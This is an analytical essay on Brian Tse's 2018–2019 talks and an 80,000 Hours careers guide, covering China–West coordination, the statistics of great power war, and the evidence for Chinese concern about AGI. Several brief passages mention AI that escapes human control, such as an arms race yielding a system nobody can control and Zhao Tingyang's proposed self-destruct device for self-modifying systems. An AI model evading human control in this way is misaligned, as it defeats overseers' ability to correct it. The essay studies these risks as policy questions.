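# Brian Tse's Early Talks on China and Global Catastrophic Risk

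## The speaker, the audience and the 2018 guide to China careers

Brian Tse (谢旻希) is the founder and chief executive of Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on the safety and governance of artificial intelligence. In 2018 and 2019, before founding it, he gave three talks on war between great powers and on how China and the West might cooperate over advanced AI. Two were for audiences in effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for ways to do the most good. By 2018, some of the movement's leading figures had come to think that reducing global catastrophic risks was more urgent than supporting the health charities outsiders associated with EA. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm worldwide, such as a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster.

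The Centre for Effective Altruism runs EA Global, the movement's main conference series. Each conference lasts about three days and draws from several hundred to over a thousand people, whom the organisers select by application. For the June 2019 conference in San Francisco, *EA Global* (2019) asked for people who already had "a solid understanding of effective altruism" and wanted new skills or roles. Tse therefore did not need to persuade these listeners that unlikely catastrophes deserve attention. Many were choosing careers on that assumption, and few knew much about China.

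Tse came to the subject from finance. His entry in the Future of Life Institute's *Beneficial AGI Participants* (2019) lists studies at Harvard, Tsinghua University in Beijing and the University of Hong Kong, and work at J.P. Morgan, as an investment banker, and at a Chinese AI hardware startup. By January 2019 he was a policy affiliate of the Center for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He had written the Chinese version of the OpenAI Charter and had advised the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder of effective altruist causes, on its grants. He was also leading the effective altruism community in the Chinese-speaking world.

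The three talks were these:

- **2018, EA Global London:** on war between great powers.
- **5 January 2019, Beneficial AGI conference, Puerto Rico:** on Chinese views of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and on ways to coordinate over it.
- **2019, EA Global, probably San Francisco, 21–23 June:** on cooperation between China and the West on AI safety.

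The city of the last talk is inferred. It isn't in the published transcript of Tse's remarks, and EA Global also met in London that year. The cover slide of the January talk, Tse (2019), *Towards a global community of shared future in AGI*, is confusing because it reads "Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AGI", but Asilomar, in California, was the site of the 2017 conference. Gronlund (2019), in *Beneficial AGI 2019*, and CSER, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, which took part, both place the 2019 conference in Puerto Rico.

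The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, organised that conference for AI researchers and for specialists in economics, law, policy and ethics. It was not an effective altruism event. The Chinese guests came from Tencent, Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and elsewhere. The day after his talk, Tse moderated a panel on cooperation between universities and companies. The speakers included Jason Si, dean of the Tencent Research Institute.

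### The case for China specialists

Tse first set out a position to the movement in February 2018, before he gave any of these talks. He and Benjamin Todd published a careers guide, *Improving Sino-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks and other key problems*, at 80,000 Hours, an organisation within the movement that advises people on how to do good through their work. They argued that the movement knew too little about China and that some of its members should make a career of learning more.

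80,000 Hours has since revised the guide, which no longer names Tse prominently. It describes an unnamed "expert" who spent several weeks researching Chinese careers. The expert's biography is Tse's, with study at Tsinghua and Hong Kong and work for J.P. Morgan and an AI startup in Beijing. Much of the 2018 wording survives. The live version, *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks*, still opens with the AI plan that China unveiled "last summer", meaning 2017. Other passages are newer. Where an early excerpt from Todd and Tse mentions the Open Philanthropy Project, the live text uses the funder's present name, Coefficient Giving. The guide still states that no Chinese organisation explicitly works on long-term AI safety, but then links to a later article that lists several.

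The guide's case starts from China's importance to nearly every problem the movement cared about. China emitted 30% of the world's carbon dioxide, had become the largest consumer of factory-farmed meat, was a nuclear power and North Korea's largest trading partner, and had almost a fifth of the people a pandemic might infect. The guide ranked China third in AI, after the United States and Britain, and counted Britain only because the AI company DeepMind had its headquarters in London. Western knowledge of China lagged far behind the country's importance. In 2013 American colleges had about 61,000 students of Chinese and 198,000 of French. According to the guide, the movement's organisations were struggling to find anyone who understood both effective altruism and China, or who knew the relevant Chinese experts.

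The movement's organisations could have hired people who already knew China. 80,000 Hours argues that foreign policy specialists tend to think in terms of national interest, whereas the movement wants to help all people equally, and that its organisations would find it hard to use the judgement of someone unfamiliar with their ideas and terms. This argument has some merit, since an adviser whom nobody trusts has no influence. But the guide does not mention that a movement will be slow to learn where its outlook is wrong if it takes advice on China only from people who share that outlook.

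The guide's "rough guess" was at least ten specialists within a few years, though the introduction to the live version says ten to twenty. The guide defines a specialist as someone who has spent at least three years studying the relevant topics, living in China, or both. It bases the figure of ten on four people for AI, two for biological risks, two for foreign relations and one for something else, although these add up to nine. Since many who started would not finish, the guide describes it as reasonable for thirty or more to try the path seriously and to aim for a network of over 100 people within two years.

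This staffing plan doesn't show how much work the organisations had for ten such people. The step from ten to thirty assumes that about two in three will drop out or go elsewhere, but the guide gives no evidence for this. The three-year threshold has better support because, according to the guide, conversational Chinese takes six to eighteen months of full-time study and written business Chinese takes several years.

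The guide advised its readers to live in China and also suggested that they work on China policy in Western governments, but living in China could make those jobs harder to get. *China-related AI safety and governance*, a later career review by 80,000 Hours, reports advice that a background in China, possibly even a visit, could rule a person out of some of them. It also cites Helen Toner, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, who has suggested that long stays or close contact with Chinese nationals could make it harder to get an American security clearance. The review expects only a small fraction of think tank posts to need a clearance, so the problem mostly affects government jobs, where a specialist might have had the most direct influence on policy.

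### The argument against outreach

The guide advised against spreading effective altruism in China. This is its most distinctive advice and the part that can most securely be dated to 2018, because Todd (2018) made the same case in almost the same words in *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages* on 5 March of that year.

Todd began with his own organisation's mistakes. 80,000 Hours became known early on for "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job in order to donate the salary, and many people still thought this was its main advice after years of denials. Articles stay online and first impressions persist, which Todd called "lock in". The danger was greater in China because the state practises censorship and one-party governments are often wary of private groups that want to bring about change from below. According to the guide, an organisation blacklisted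 by the authorities would suffer a nearly irreversible setback.

In the first Chinese translation of "effective altruism", 有效利他主义, the word for altruism implied a great deal of self-sacrifice. The phrase also sounded foreign and resembled the name of a political ideology, which the government might not welcome. One candidate for "existential risk", 生存危机, was one character away from the title of a computer game. Much of the English material also suited China poorly. It urged people to give to charities in Africa, but Chinese donors seldom gave abroad, and the government had forbidden foreign nonprofits to raise funds in the country. Todd thought a Chinese writer might do better to quote Mozi, who taught universal concern for all people around 400 BC, than the Australian philosopher Peter Singer.

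Todd proposed talking with a few people who had relevant expertise instead of doing outreach. He argued that one very committed person might put in ten times the effort of a casual supporter and use it ten times as well, and so be worth a hundred casual supporters. Written material in the new language could wait until there was a community of about 100 people to test it.

One reader of the post objected that most of its arguments were against mass publicity, not translation. A small group that meets in private still needs something to read, and if the worry is fidelity to the ideas, a careful translation is safer than leaving each country to write its own version. Todd replied that in practice people who translate a book also release it widely, and that translations would be better if they came after the conversations. He had also anticipated the objection that without publicity nobody would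 turn up to converse, and he answered it with a survey in which members said they got involved through a personal referral more often than through the media. The survey is weak evidence about China because it covered people who had already joined, largely in countries where the books and articles had been available for years, and Todd himself acknowledged that the media might have contributed to some of the referrals.

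People with experience supported his main point, that person-to-person contact should come first. An organiser from the German-speaking countries, where the movement had translated its books early, wrote that journalists there still saw the movement as a scheme for donating to charity and kept quoting Singer's views on infanticide. Letian Wang, a Chinese national living in the West, broadly agreed with him.

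The few later accounts from China go further than the guide did. *AI Safety in China*, a forum post from about 2023 by a Chinese writer who hoped to enter the field, calls effective altruism "a toxic brand in China" and blames "the idea of altruism itself". One reply said that many Chinese families remember being duped by people who claimed to be morally superior. Another mentioned Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur and effective altruism donor whose exchange collapsed in scandal in 2022, four years after the guide.

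If that diagnosis is right, the guide underestimated the problem, because a better translation would not remove a dislike of professed altruism. The two explanations may be connected, though. The Communist Party has for decades held up selfless citizens such as the soldier Lei Feng as models, and a phrase that suggests sacrifice and ends in the Chinese equivalent of "-ism" could well remind people of that. The diagnosis is the opinion of one person with a single semester of graduate study, and other readers of the post disputed several of its generalisations about China.

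A student fellowship at NYU Shanghai ran for two semesters from September 2022. Its organiser kept the movement's vocabulary out of the advertising. In the final semester, nine of the twelve students completed the eight-week programme, and about four took a full or trial pledge to give away part of their income. Students at a joint Chinese-American university are not representative of the country, but these students did not reject the ideas. The obstacle was official approval. The university's committee for student clubs worried about foreign influence, partly because of the group's ties to the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford, and the organiser eventually suspended the group. Todd and Tse had warned of something close to this, although Todd had recommended small discussion groups of this kind as the safer course.

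Both accounts also call into question the guide's advice that specialists should have connections and trust within effective altruism, since in China those connections may count against them. *AI Safety in China* recommends that people working on AI safety there dissociate themselves from the movement entirely. Tse's public description of himself has changed in that direction, whatever the reason. His 2019 biography described him as leading the movement's Chinese-speaking community, while *Brian TSE* (2025), from the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), presents him as the head of an organisation for AI safety and governance and doesn't mention effective altruism.

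### What followed

The career review also narrowed its subject, from a broad list of causes to AI alone. One job it suggests is advising on Chinese translations of books about AI safety, such as Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, although Todd had wanted to delay translation for effective altruism.

The review is also more guarded than the guide. 80,000 Hours "recommended" the guide's path, but recommended the AI path only "sometimes", for people whom it especially suits. The review expects the typical person who takes the AI path to have little impact, and warns that someone who acts alone could do widespread damage. 80,000 Hours saw more people exploring the area after 2018 and estimated that, as of 2021, about 100 people worldwide were working full time on coordination between China and the West over AI safety and governance. This rough estimate starts from a guess that fewer than 1,000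 people worked in AI governance, and assumes that under a tenth of them worked on China because three of the sixty staff at two organisations did. Applying that one-in-twenty ratio directly would give fifty people at most. We can't tell from either figure whether the movement got its ten specialists, since the guide was counting members of the movement across all its causes.

The review names the 2018 guide as its forerunner and recommends a syllabus on AI and China that Tse compiled with Jeffrey Ding and two others, but it does not credit his talks.

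Later EA Global conferences also covered China. Ding, a doctoral researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, spoke at the 2019 London conference, and EA Global (2019), in *Jeffrey Ding*, introduced China as "an indispensable nation" in AI governance. In October 2023, a panel at EA Global Boston discussed nuclear, biological and AI risks between the United States and China. Its tone was very different from Tse's, with one of the two experts introducing himself as perhaps the biggest China hawk at his think tank.

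Tse's talks did not necessarily lead to these later sessions. Ding drew on more than seventy issues of his own newsletter of translations from Chinese. By 2023 the rivalry between the two countries over AI was in the news every week, so a conference on catastrophic risk would have had enough reason to discuss China even if Tse had stayed in banking.

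## The 2018 talk on war between great powers

In *Risks from Great Power Conflicts*, a talk at EA Global London in 2018, Tse made the case for paying attention to war between great powers. He assessed it by the criteria that effective altruists apply to any cause: how large the problem is, how few people work on it and how much extra work would help. He argued that the long peace since 1945 might be luck, that a new war could be catastrophic and that parts of the problem were neglected. He said he was unsure whether anyone could do much about it.

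Tse used "great powers" to mean the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China. They are the permanent members of the UN Security Council and the only states formally recognized as nuclear powers, and together they account for more than half of the world's military spending.

### Luck or a lasting decline

The historian John Lewis Gaddis called the period since the Second World War the Long Peace, and the psychologist Steven Pinker popularized the idea in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). Tse began with Pinker's evidence. Five hundred years ago the great powers were almost always fighting one another, and the share of time they spent at war has fallen steadily since. Their wars grew deadlier until 1945. After that, for the first time in modern history, the wars became fewer, shorter and less deadly at the same time. Pinker credits trade, democracy and international society,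 and expects the trend to continue.

Tse contrasted this with the work of Cirillo and Taleb, two specialists in the statistics of extreme events. *On the tail risk of violent conflict and its underestimation* (2015) studied conflicts over the past two thousand years, 565 of them in the revised version. The death tolls follow a power law, so most wars are fairly small and a handful account for most of the deaths. Long gaps between the largest wars are normal in such a record. The big conflicts since 1500 also fit a Poisson process with a constant rate, meaning that they occur at random and the time since the last one doesn't affect when the next will come.

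Cirillo and Taleb reply directly to Pinker in *The Decline of Violent Conflicts*. They recall the writer H. T. Buckle, who announced in 1858 that war was steadily declining. Buckle pointed to nearly forty years of peace and asked how much moral feelings had contributed to it, but the century that followed was the most murderous in history.

How much luck the Long Peace would need depends on how often very large wars occur. If wars that kill at least ten million people arrive at random, once every *m* years on average, the chance of none in *t* years is e^(−t/m). Tse gave the average as once a century and the length of the peace as 70 years, so the chance is e^(−0.7), or about 50%. A commenter on the transcript of Tse's talk suggested, as a rule of thumb, that the average wait is 14 years times the square root of the deaths in millions. For ten million deaths that gives 44 years, which lowers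 the chance of 70 years without such a war to about 21%.

| Basis for the average wait | Years between wars | Chance of 70 peaceful years |
|---|---|---|
| Tse | 100 | 50% |
| Forum commenter's rule | 44 | 21% |
| Cirillo and Taleb, deaths scaled to today's population | 52 | 26% |
| Cirillo and Taleb, deaths as recorded | 133 | 59% |

The rule agrees fairly well with the paper. The commenter fitted it to the scaled figures, which count an ancient war by the share of humanity it killed. It matches them closely for wars of one or two million deaths and is about 15% too low at ten million. Tse's "once every century" is close to the 102 years that the first version of the paper gave for deaths as recorded. That figure later rose to 133.

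Tse presented these as figures for great power wars, but Cirillo and Taleb also counted rebellions and even some murderous dictatorships, such as Stalin's. 80,000 Hours' problem profile *Great power conflict* gives a more direct count of about two great power wars per century over the past 500 years. At that rate, the chance of one breaking out is about 2% a year, and the chance of 80 years without one is about 20%. On this count, the peace looks somewhat less like luck than it did on Tse's figure, though luck remains quite possible.

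The economist Michael Spagat defended Pinker in Sense About Science USA's *Is the Risk of War Declining* (2015). He wrote that if the average wait for a huge war had jumped from 100 years to 500 in 1945, anyone who looked only at the dates and sizes of wars would need centuries to notice. He therefore wanted to consider other evidence too, such as the spread of democracy, trade and international organisations, and he thought it far-fetched that Europe could now descend into another world war. He also objected to treating Roman infantry, Mongol horsemen and nuclear missiles as products of one unchanging process. Cirillo and Taleb deny that wars share a single source, but extending the old rate past 1945 requires assuming that nothing important changed.

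Spagat's example can also be used to estimate how strongly the peace supports a decline in war. With a 500-year wait, 70 peaceful years would have had an 87% chance, against 50% at the old rate. Someone who first thought the two equally likely should now put the probability of a decline at about 64%. The peace is therefore modest evidence of a decline, and Cirillo went too far when he wrote, in his part of *Forecasting* (2020), that a relative peace of a few decades "means nothing statistically". He and Taleb reached a more defensible conclusion in their reply to Pinker, that the data favour neither side. Spagat, from the other side of the debate, has come close to the same position, granting in a lecture that the world may simply have had 70 years of good luck.

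Nuclear weapons complicate both accounts. Tse noted that many people think they changed the process that produces wars, which would make the old record a poor guide. The commenter with the rule of thumb suspected that nuclear weapons had made wars of one to twenty million deaths rarer but had raised the share that would kill hundreds of millions or more. If so, Pinker could be right that great power war has become less likely without the world being any safer. Near misses make the luck explanation more plausible. Asked about them, Tse recalled a count of almost 40, and another commenter thought he had in mind a paper by Baum and colleagues on the probability of nuclear war.

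Tse also cited a 2015 poll of 50 experts, in which 60% thought the risk had grown over the previous decade and 52% expected the risk of nuclear war between great powers to grow over the next. Their median estimate was a 5% chance, within 20 years, of a nuclear great power war that killed at least 80 million people. The Project for Study of the 21st Century, which ran the poll, gives 6.8% for a nuclear war deadlier than the Second World War in *Is the risk of nuclear war rising* (2015). That figure is probably the mean, which a few high estimates can pull above the median. The panel was also more mixed than Tse's phrase "international relations experts" suggests, since it included military officials and insurance specialists.

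If the 5% held for each of the next four 20-year periods, the chance of such a war over 80 years would be 18.5%. But 80,000 Hours is sceptical of the poll because the pollsters did not publish the experts' names or track records, how they asked for the estimates, how widely the answers varied or what would count as a war. The poll is reasonable evidence that some professionals were worried in 2015, but its probability estimates are unreliable.

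Finally, Tse cited theories of international relations, which he thought suggested "a lower bound of risk". He mentioned offensive realism, according to which great powers always seek regional dominance, and Graham Allison's "Thucydides' Trap", the danger of war when a rising power challenges a ruling one. Allison found that 12 of 16 such transitions ended in war, but most other analyses find a smaller effect. These theories give reasons why great powers might fight, but they don't establish a minimum probability of war.

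### War as a risk factor

Tse quoted a 1% chance of extinction from nuclear war this century, which he attributed to academics at an Oxford conference. The figure comes from *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), which reports the median answers to an informal questionnaire about disasters before 2100, handed out at the event. Wikipedia's *Global catastrophic risk* notes that Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". The median estimate for extinction from all wars together was 4%, which would have suited Tse's subject better and sounded more alarming.

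Later estimates are much lower. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 forecasters about existential and catastrophic risks. The superforecasters among them, who had exceptional records of predicting events, put the chance of nuclear extinction by 2100 at 0.074%. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord had given a 0.1% chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war by 2120, a broader category that includes a permanent collapse of civilisation. Tse did warn his audience that nobody understands the climatic effects of a nuclear war very well and that the models could be wrong.

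Tse's main argument, which doesn't depend on the 1%, compared great power conflict to tobacco, a risk factor for many diseases. Smoking can kill through lung cancer or in other ways, so counting only one disease would understate the harm. Similarly, conflict between great powers could lead to nuclear winter and mass starvation, but it could also make other catastrophes more likely. Tse extended the comparison to the causes of conflict, saying that a new technology may give great powers more to fight about, just as a lower tobacco tax leads more people to smoke.

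Advanced AI was Tse's chief example of an indirect route. War, or the fear of it, brings public money into technology and speeds up its development. Governments then accept more danger to get the technology first. If they treat AI this way, developers may do less safety research or apply less of it, which could produce a system that nobody can control. Tse relied on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for this argument. He cited India as a historical example of the pattern, since it developed a nuclear weapons programme after its 1962 war with China.

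The example supports the idea that war makes a state want powerful weapons, but it does not show that India took reckless risks with safety, which is the part of the argument that matters most for AI. India is also missing from Tse's list of great powers, although he discussed it again when a listener asked about climate change. He said that if China or India used geoengineering to cool its own climate, the other could suffer, and a conflict between them could be catastrophic. 80,000 Hours uses a different list (the United States, China, Russia and India), which fits his examples better.

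Another difficulty with the comparison is that researchers can compare smokers with non-smokers, but they can't observe a world without great power rivalry. It is also unclear whether war or rivalry is the risk factor. Tse agreed with the moderator's suggestion that most of the danger might come from rivalry and escalation without open war. The Cold War supports that view. 80,000 Hours points out that the number of nuclear warheads rose from about 300 in 1950 to over 64,000 in 1986, although the superpowers never fought each other directly.

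### Neglected technologies and doubtful remedies

Tse granted that much of the field was crowded. Governments wanted to avoid war, the American budget for nuclear security was tens of billions of dollars, and peace movements and university departments already worked on the subject. He saw gaps outside the United States and in research free of national interests, and his model for such research was the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. But he expected the largest gap to be in emerging technologies, because most scholars of international relations paid them little attention.

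His examples were space mining, molecular nanotechnology, geoengineering and gene editing. States might compete for resources on the moon and asteroids, for instance, or fear a rival that used gene editing to raise the abilities of its population. One reader of the transcript accepted the general argument but guessed that AI and bioweapons were far more dangerous. This reader thought space mining and gene editing were many decades from having a significant effect, and saw little chance of stopping China from editing genes.

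The objection is fair about priorities. Tse had discussed AI at length, but as something war might make more dangerous, and he had counted biological weapons among the conventional risks that professionals already studied. His list of neglected causes of war therefore included some of the weakest candidates, such as space mining and geoengineering, which he told the audience were possible within 10 to 15 years.

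Tse called his views on solutions "pretty speculative". The first solution he considered was international dialogue. During the Cold War, he said, Japan, France, Germany, Britain and the United States decided that peace was desirable and settled disputes through the United Nations and other forums. He acknowledged that dialogue may achieve little unless the parties' interests already align. His example tends to support this objection, since all five countries were on the same side in the Cold War.

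Tse's discussion of trade drew on *Economic Interdependence and War*, which argues that leaders have a reason to preserve peace when they expect trade to keep growing, but if they expect to lose that trade, they may decide that war now is better than submission later. He concluded that promoting trade helps only in some circumstances, which also weakens one of Pinker's explanations for the Long Peace. Arms control might improve stability, but he thought it too early to judge the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons or the campaign to take missiles off high alert.

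Tse's best guess was that research to identify the important questions would be "somewhat useful", and he suggested careers in the civil service, think tanks and effective altruist organisations. He thought effective altruists might contribute a cosmopolitan outlook and a habit of setting explicit priorities. Although he had said he was most uncertain about how solvable great power war was, he proposed that it could be "Cause X", the philosopher William MacAskill's name for a major moral problem that the movement has overlooked.

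### From the talk to a recommended cause

The talk's influence is clearest at Effective Thesis, which helps students choose research topics. Its *Preventing Great Power Conflict*, last updated in December 2022, credits Tse's talk as the basis for its introduction. It repeats the 5% and 1% figures without the objections to either survey.

In 2018 Tse could say only that 80,000 Hours and the Open Philanthropy Project saw reducing great power conflict as a promising area to look into. 80,000 Hours now recommends it as one of the top problems to work on and estimates about a one-in-three chance of a great power war before 2050. The estimate covers any war with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year and, on each side, at least one of the four countries it counts as great powers, so it includes wars far smaller than the one in the 2015 poll.

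80,000 Hours puts the chance of an existential catastrophe directly due to war in the next century at between 0.05% and 2%, a wide range that mostly reflects how little is known. The upper end draws partly on a model by the political scientist Bear Braumoeller, in which any one war has at least a 1-in-3,300 chance of causing extinction. Fifty wars would bring that to 1.5%, which 80,000 Hours considers too high because the model extrapolates to a war over 100 times larger than the Second World War. Its alternative estimate, which starts from specific weapons, is 0.025%. From these two figures it takes a range of 0.025% to 1% for extinction, then doubles it to allow for wars that leave survivors but permanently worsen the future.

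The recommendation is also weaker than it sounds. 80,000 Hours estimates that some 13,000 people work on the relevant issues, compared with its earlier count of 400 working on existential risks from AI. It guesses that reducing the chance of conflict is at least ten times harder than reducing a specific risk, such as an engineered pandemic, by the same amount. Less conflict would lower about five risks at once, but that doesn't make up for a tenfold difference. By this estimate, most readers should work on a specific risk unless they are two or three times better suited to working on great power conflict. This comparison, which Tse had not made, is the strongest reason to doubt that he had found Cause X.

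The 80,000 Hours profile lists his talk under further reading but does not cite it for any of its estimates. But the profile's author had earlier named the EA Global talks by Tse and Dani Nedal as forerunners and described his own framework as similar, though more detailed and quantitative.

Ord brought the idea of great power war as an existential risk factor to a much wider readership in *The Precipice* (2020). Tse had made the comparison with tobacco more than a year before the book appeared, so he did not take it from the book. It is harder to establish whether he was the first, because Ord worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, where Tse was an affiliate by January 2019, and people there may have been discussing the idea before either of them presented it in public.

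## What Tse reported about Chinese views of advanced AI

Tse had argued in London that rivalry between great powers makes dangerous AI more likely. If he was right, it matters a great deal whether people in China also worry about dangerous AI. In 2019 he told two audiences that influential people there did. At the Beneficial AGI conference in January, he mostly quoted scientists, executives and political leaders as evidence. At EA Global later that year, he also cited a diplomat and a new set of ethical principles.

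### The quotations of January 2019

Tse cited as his motivation a sentence in the OpenAI Charter about the danger of late-stage AGI development becoming a race with no time for safety precautions. He then claimed that people in China took seriously the possibility of AGI in the coming decades, that influential thinkers there saw a risk to human survival, and that political leaders thought international cooperation was necessary.

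| Claim | Speaker | Position at the time | Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is possible | Huang Tiejun | Chair of computer science, Peking University | It will come, optimistically, within 15 to 30 years |
| AGI is possible | Tan Tieniu | Deputy secretary-general, Chinese Academy of Sciences | The leap from narrow to general AI is an inevitable trend |
| AGI is possible | Xu Wei | Chief scientist of general AI, Horizon Robotics | The long-term goal is machines that learn diverse tasks as efficiently as people |
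| AGI is possible | Yao Xing | Vice president, Tencent | AGI is one of the Tencent AI Lab's three strategic directions |
| AGI is possible | Zhou Bowen | Director of AI research, JD.com | There is no timetable, but seven major technical challenges remain |
| AGI is dangerous | Zhou Zhihua | Leading machine learning researcher | Serious researchers should not touch "strong AI" |
| AGI is dangerous | Zhao Tingyang | Philosopher | AI may bring the irreversible end of humanity |
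| AGI is dangerous | Zeng Yi | Deputy director, Research Center for Brain-inspired Intelligence | Students should learn to prevent existential risks |
| Cooperation is needed | Xi Jinping | President and party leader | New problems in law, security, jobs and ethics require deeper cooperation |
| Cooperation is needed | Liu He | Vice premier | Cooperation across nations and disciplines is inevitable |

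The statements about AGI vary in value. Huang made a forecast in response to an open letter on AI signed by Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, whereas Tan expressed an ambition. Tse said only that the companies "may be investing" in AGI research. His best example was Tencent, whose researchers had built Go programs, beaten the cheating built-in opponent in the strategy game StarCraft II, and published a system that could compete with the top 1% of human players in a multiplayer battle game. Yao called games the most important path to AGI. But Tencent also sells games, so it had reason to do this work even without any interest in AGI.

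Tse also cited a median Chinese forecast of 28 years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the 2016 survey behind this figure, which asked 352 machine learning researchers when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median was 28 years for China and 76 for the United States. However, the survey grouped respondents by where they had taken their first degree, and many of the Asian respondents were by then studying or working outside Asia. All respondents had published at one of two international conferences. "China's median" on Tse's slide is therefore the median forecast of internationally published researchers who had been undergraduates in China, some of whom may have worked outside the country.

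The answers also depended heavily on the question. Respondents with Asian first degrees expected machines to outdo people at every task in 30 years, but did not expect them to take over the job of an AI researcher for 109 years. These forecasts are inconsistent, and those of North Americans and Europeans were inconsistent in the same way. The regional difference still seems real, though smaller than Tse's audience would have thought. In a later survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), respondents with Asian first degrees expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than other respondents did.

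The warnings about human survival are better evidence, because Zhou Zhihua and Zhao raised the subject directly and had little to gain from it. Zhou told colleagues not to work on one part of their own field. Zhao wrote a long essay, which Ding translated and summarised for English readers in *The Bostrom of China?*. Zhao thought that superintelligence would be safe only if energy were practically unlimited, so that people and machines did not compete for it, and if engineers built in a device that destroyed any system that tried to modify its own programming. He also wanted a new world politics based on *tianxia*, or "all under heaven", his version of a classical Chinese idea of a single world order. Ding had not heard of Zhao until a friend sent him the essay, but a professor of political philosophy he asked said that Zhao was very influential in China.

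The political quotations support much less. Tse was right that China's leaders called for cooperation, but the quotations don't show that they did so because of the risks that worried his audience. In the passages Tse chose, neither Xi nor Liu mentioned AGI or a threat to human survival. Xi wanted cooperation on security, but also on technology exchange, data sharing and markets, which any government with a growing AI industry might want.

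### Fu Ying and the Beijing AI Principles

At EA Global, Tse cited Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, who had said that Chinese technologists and policymakers agreed that AI threatened humankind. At the World Peace Forum, she had added that countries should cooperate in advance to prevent the threat. Her remarks supported Tse's case much better than Xi's statement did, although they were still one diplomat's description of what other people thought.

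Tse gave most weight to the Beijing AI Principles, which he called China's most significant contribution on the need to avoid a malicious AI race. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019), published on 25 May, encourages continuous research on the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence. It also calls for international cooperation on governance "to avoid malicious AI race", as quoted in Digital Watch's *Chinese institutes and companies launch Beijing AI Principles*. Peking University, Tsinghua, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent endorsed the text. A commentator in TechNode's *Beijing AI Principles* (2019) found the text bland on the surface but thought it moved the global discussion forward.

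The principles are weaker as independent evidence. The lead drafter was Zeng Yi, whom Tse had already quoted in January, and Tse seems to have taken part too. In a 2025 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, he recalled working with the Beijing Academy on "one of the first AI ethics principles from Chinese institutions", almost certainly these. The text does carry more weight than a speech by one professor, because Chinese universities and companies put their names to it. But if Tse helped to write it, he was not well placed to present it as a sign of what others believe.

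Tse also said he understood that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the warnings of Hawking and others, and the Asilomar AI Principles, which researchers had drawn up at the 2017 conference, had all meaningfully influenced Chinese thinkers. Most of this is well supported. Huang's forecast was a reaction to Hawking and Musk, and *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper" (Excerpts)*, DigiChina's translation of a 2018 Chinese white paper, cites both men and the Asilomar Principles. The evidence for Bostrom's book is thinner, since it was Ding who compared Zhao to Bostrom. If Chinese experts had learned to worry from Western books and letters, their statements partly repeated the movement's own views, though they may still have held those views sincerely.

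### Problems of translation

In January Tse listed "AI safety vs AI security" among the short-term challenges. Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety from accidents and security against attackers. In his slides, Tse translated it as "safe" in a principle of Robin Li, the head of Baidu, and as "secure" in a speech by Tan Tieniu. He called the white paper the "AI Security/Safety White Paper", while DigiChina used "Security" in its translation.

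The ambiguity matters most when officials promise *anquan*, because a regulator in Beijing may mean controlling forbidden content while a listener in San Francisco may think of keeping AI systems under human control. Singer, Elmgren and Guest write in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025) that China's 2023 rules on generative AI require *anquan* assessments that focus mainly on politically sensitive output.

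The slides also list "competence vs consciousness" as a challenge. Tse probably meant that Western safety researchers worry about what a system can do, whether or not it is conscious, while Chinese writers often describe the danger as machines becoming conscious. Many people reserve Zhou Zhihua's term, "strong AI", for machines with minds. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes a similar confusion in a 2021 paper by Huang and six colleagues. They named "uncontrollability of consciousness" as one source of risk from AGI, but they seem to have meant an ability to learn efficiently in one place and the evasion of human control in another.

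Tse ended his EA Global talk with "harmony in diversity", which he compared to President Kennedy's hope for a world "safe for diversity". The transcript omits the Mandarin, but he presumably said *hé ér bù tóng* (和而不同), a phrase from the *Analects* of Confucius that means roughly "in harmony but not the same". Confucius described how a good man behaves towards others, whereas Kennedy meant rival political systems that compete without fighting. The phrase can be applied to states, but calling it a "similar doctrine" makes the two ideas sound closer than they are.

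His other example was wrong by the usual standards of linguists. Near the start of the talk he said that *wēijī* (危机), the word for "crisis", combines a character meaning danger with one meaning opportunity. The sinologist Victor Mair, in Pinyin.info's *"Crisis" Does NOT Equal "Danger" Plus "Opportunity"*, agrees about *wēi* but explains that *jī* here means something like a crucial point, when something begins or changes. *Jī* is part of *jīhuì*, the word for opportunity, but doesn't mean "opportunity" on its own. In the third century *wēijī* meant "latent danger", and it acquired its modern sense around 1900, probably by way of Japanese.

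Tse's mistake also appears in China. Language Log's *"Crisis" mentality infects China* reproduces a Chinese news caption that reads "In danger there is opportunity", which Mair calls specious reasoning. *The Etymology of the Character Wei*, on the China studies site The China Story, also translates *jī* as "opportunity". Tse's argument did not depend on his explanation, which is wrong as etymology but matches a play on words that some Chinese speakers now use.

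### How much the quotations could show

Even if the translations are perfect, the method has a serious weakness, because Tse chose about a dozen people from a country with thousands of AI researchers and did not say how many others thought AGI fanciful or harmless. None of the people he quoted committed a laboratory to testing, delaying or abandoning a system. A government can also let professors express worry in public while it pays their universities to build AI as fast as possible.

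According to Logogram, Huang later signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and has said that responding to the risks of AI deserves as much investment as developing the technology. But the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which he chairs, has not produced much safety research.

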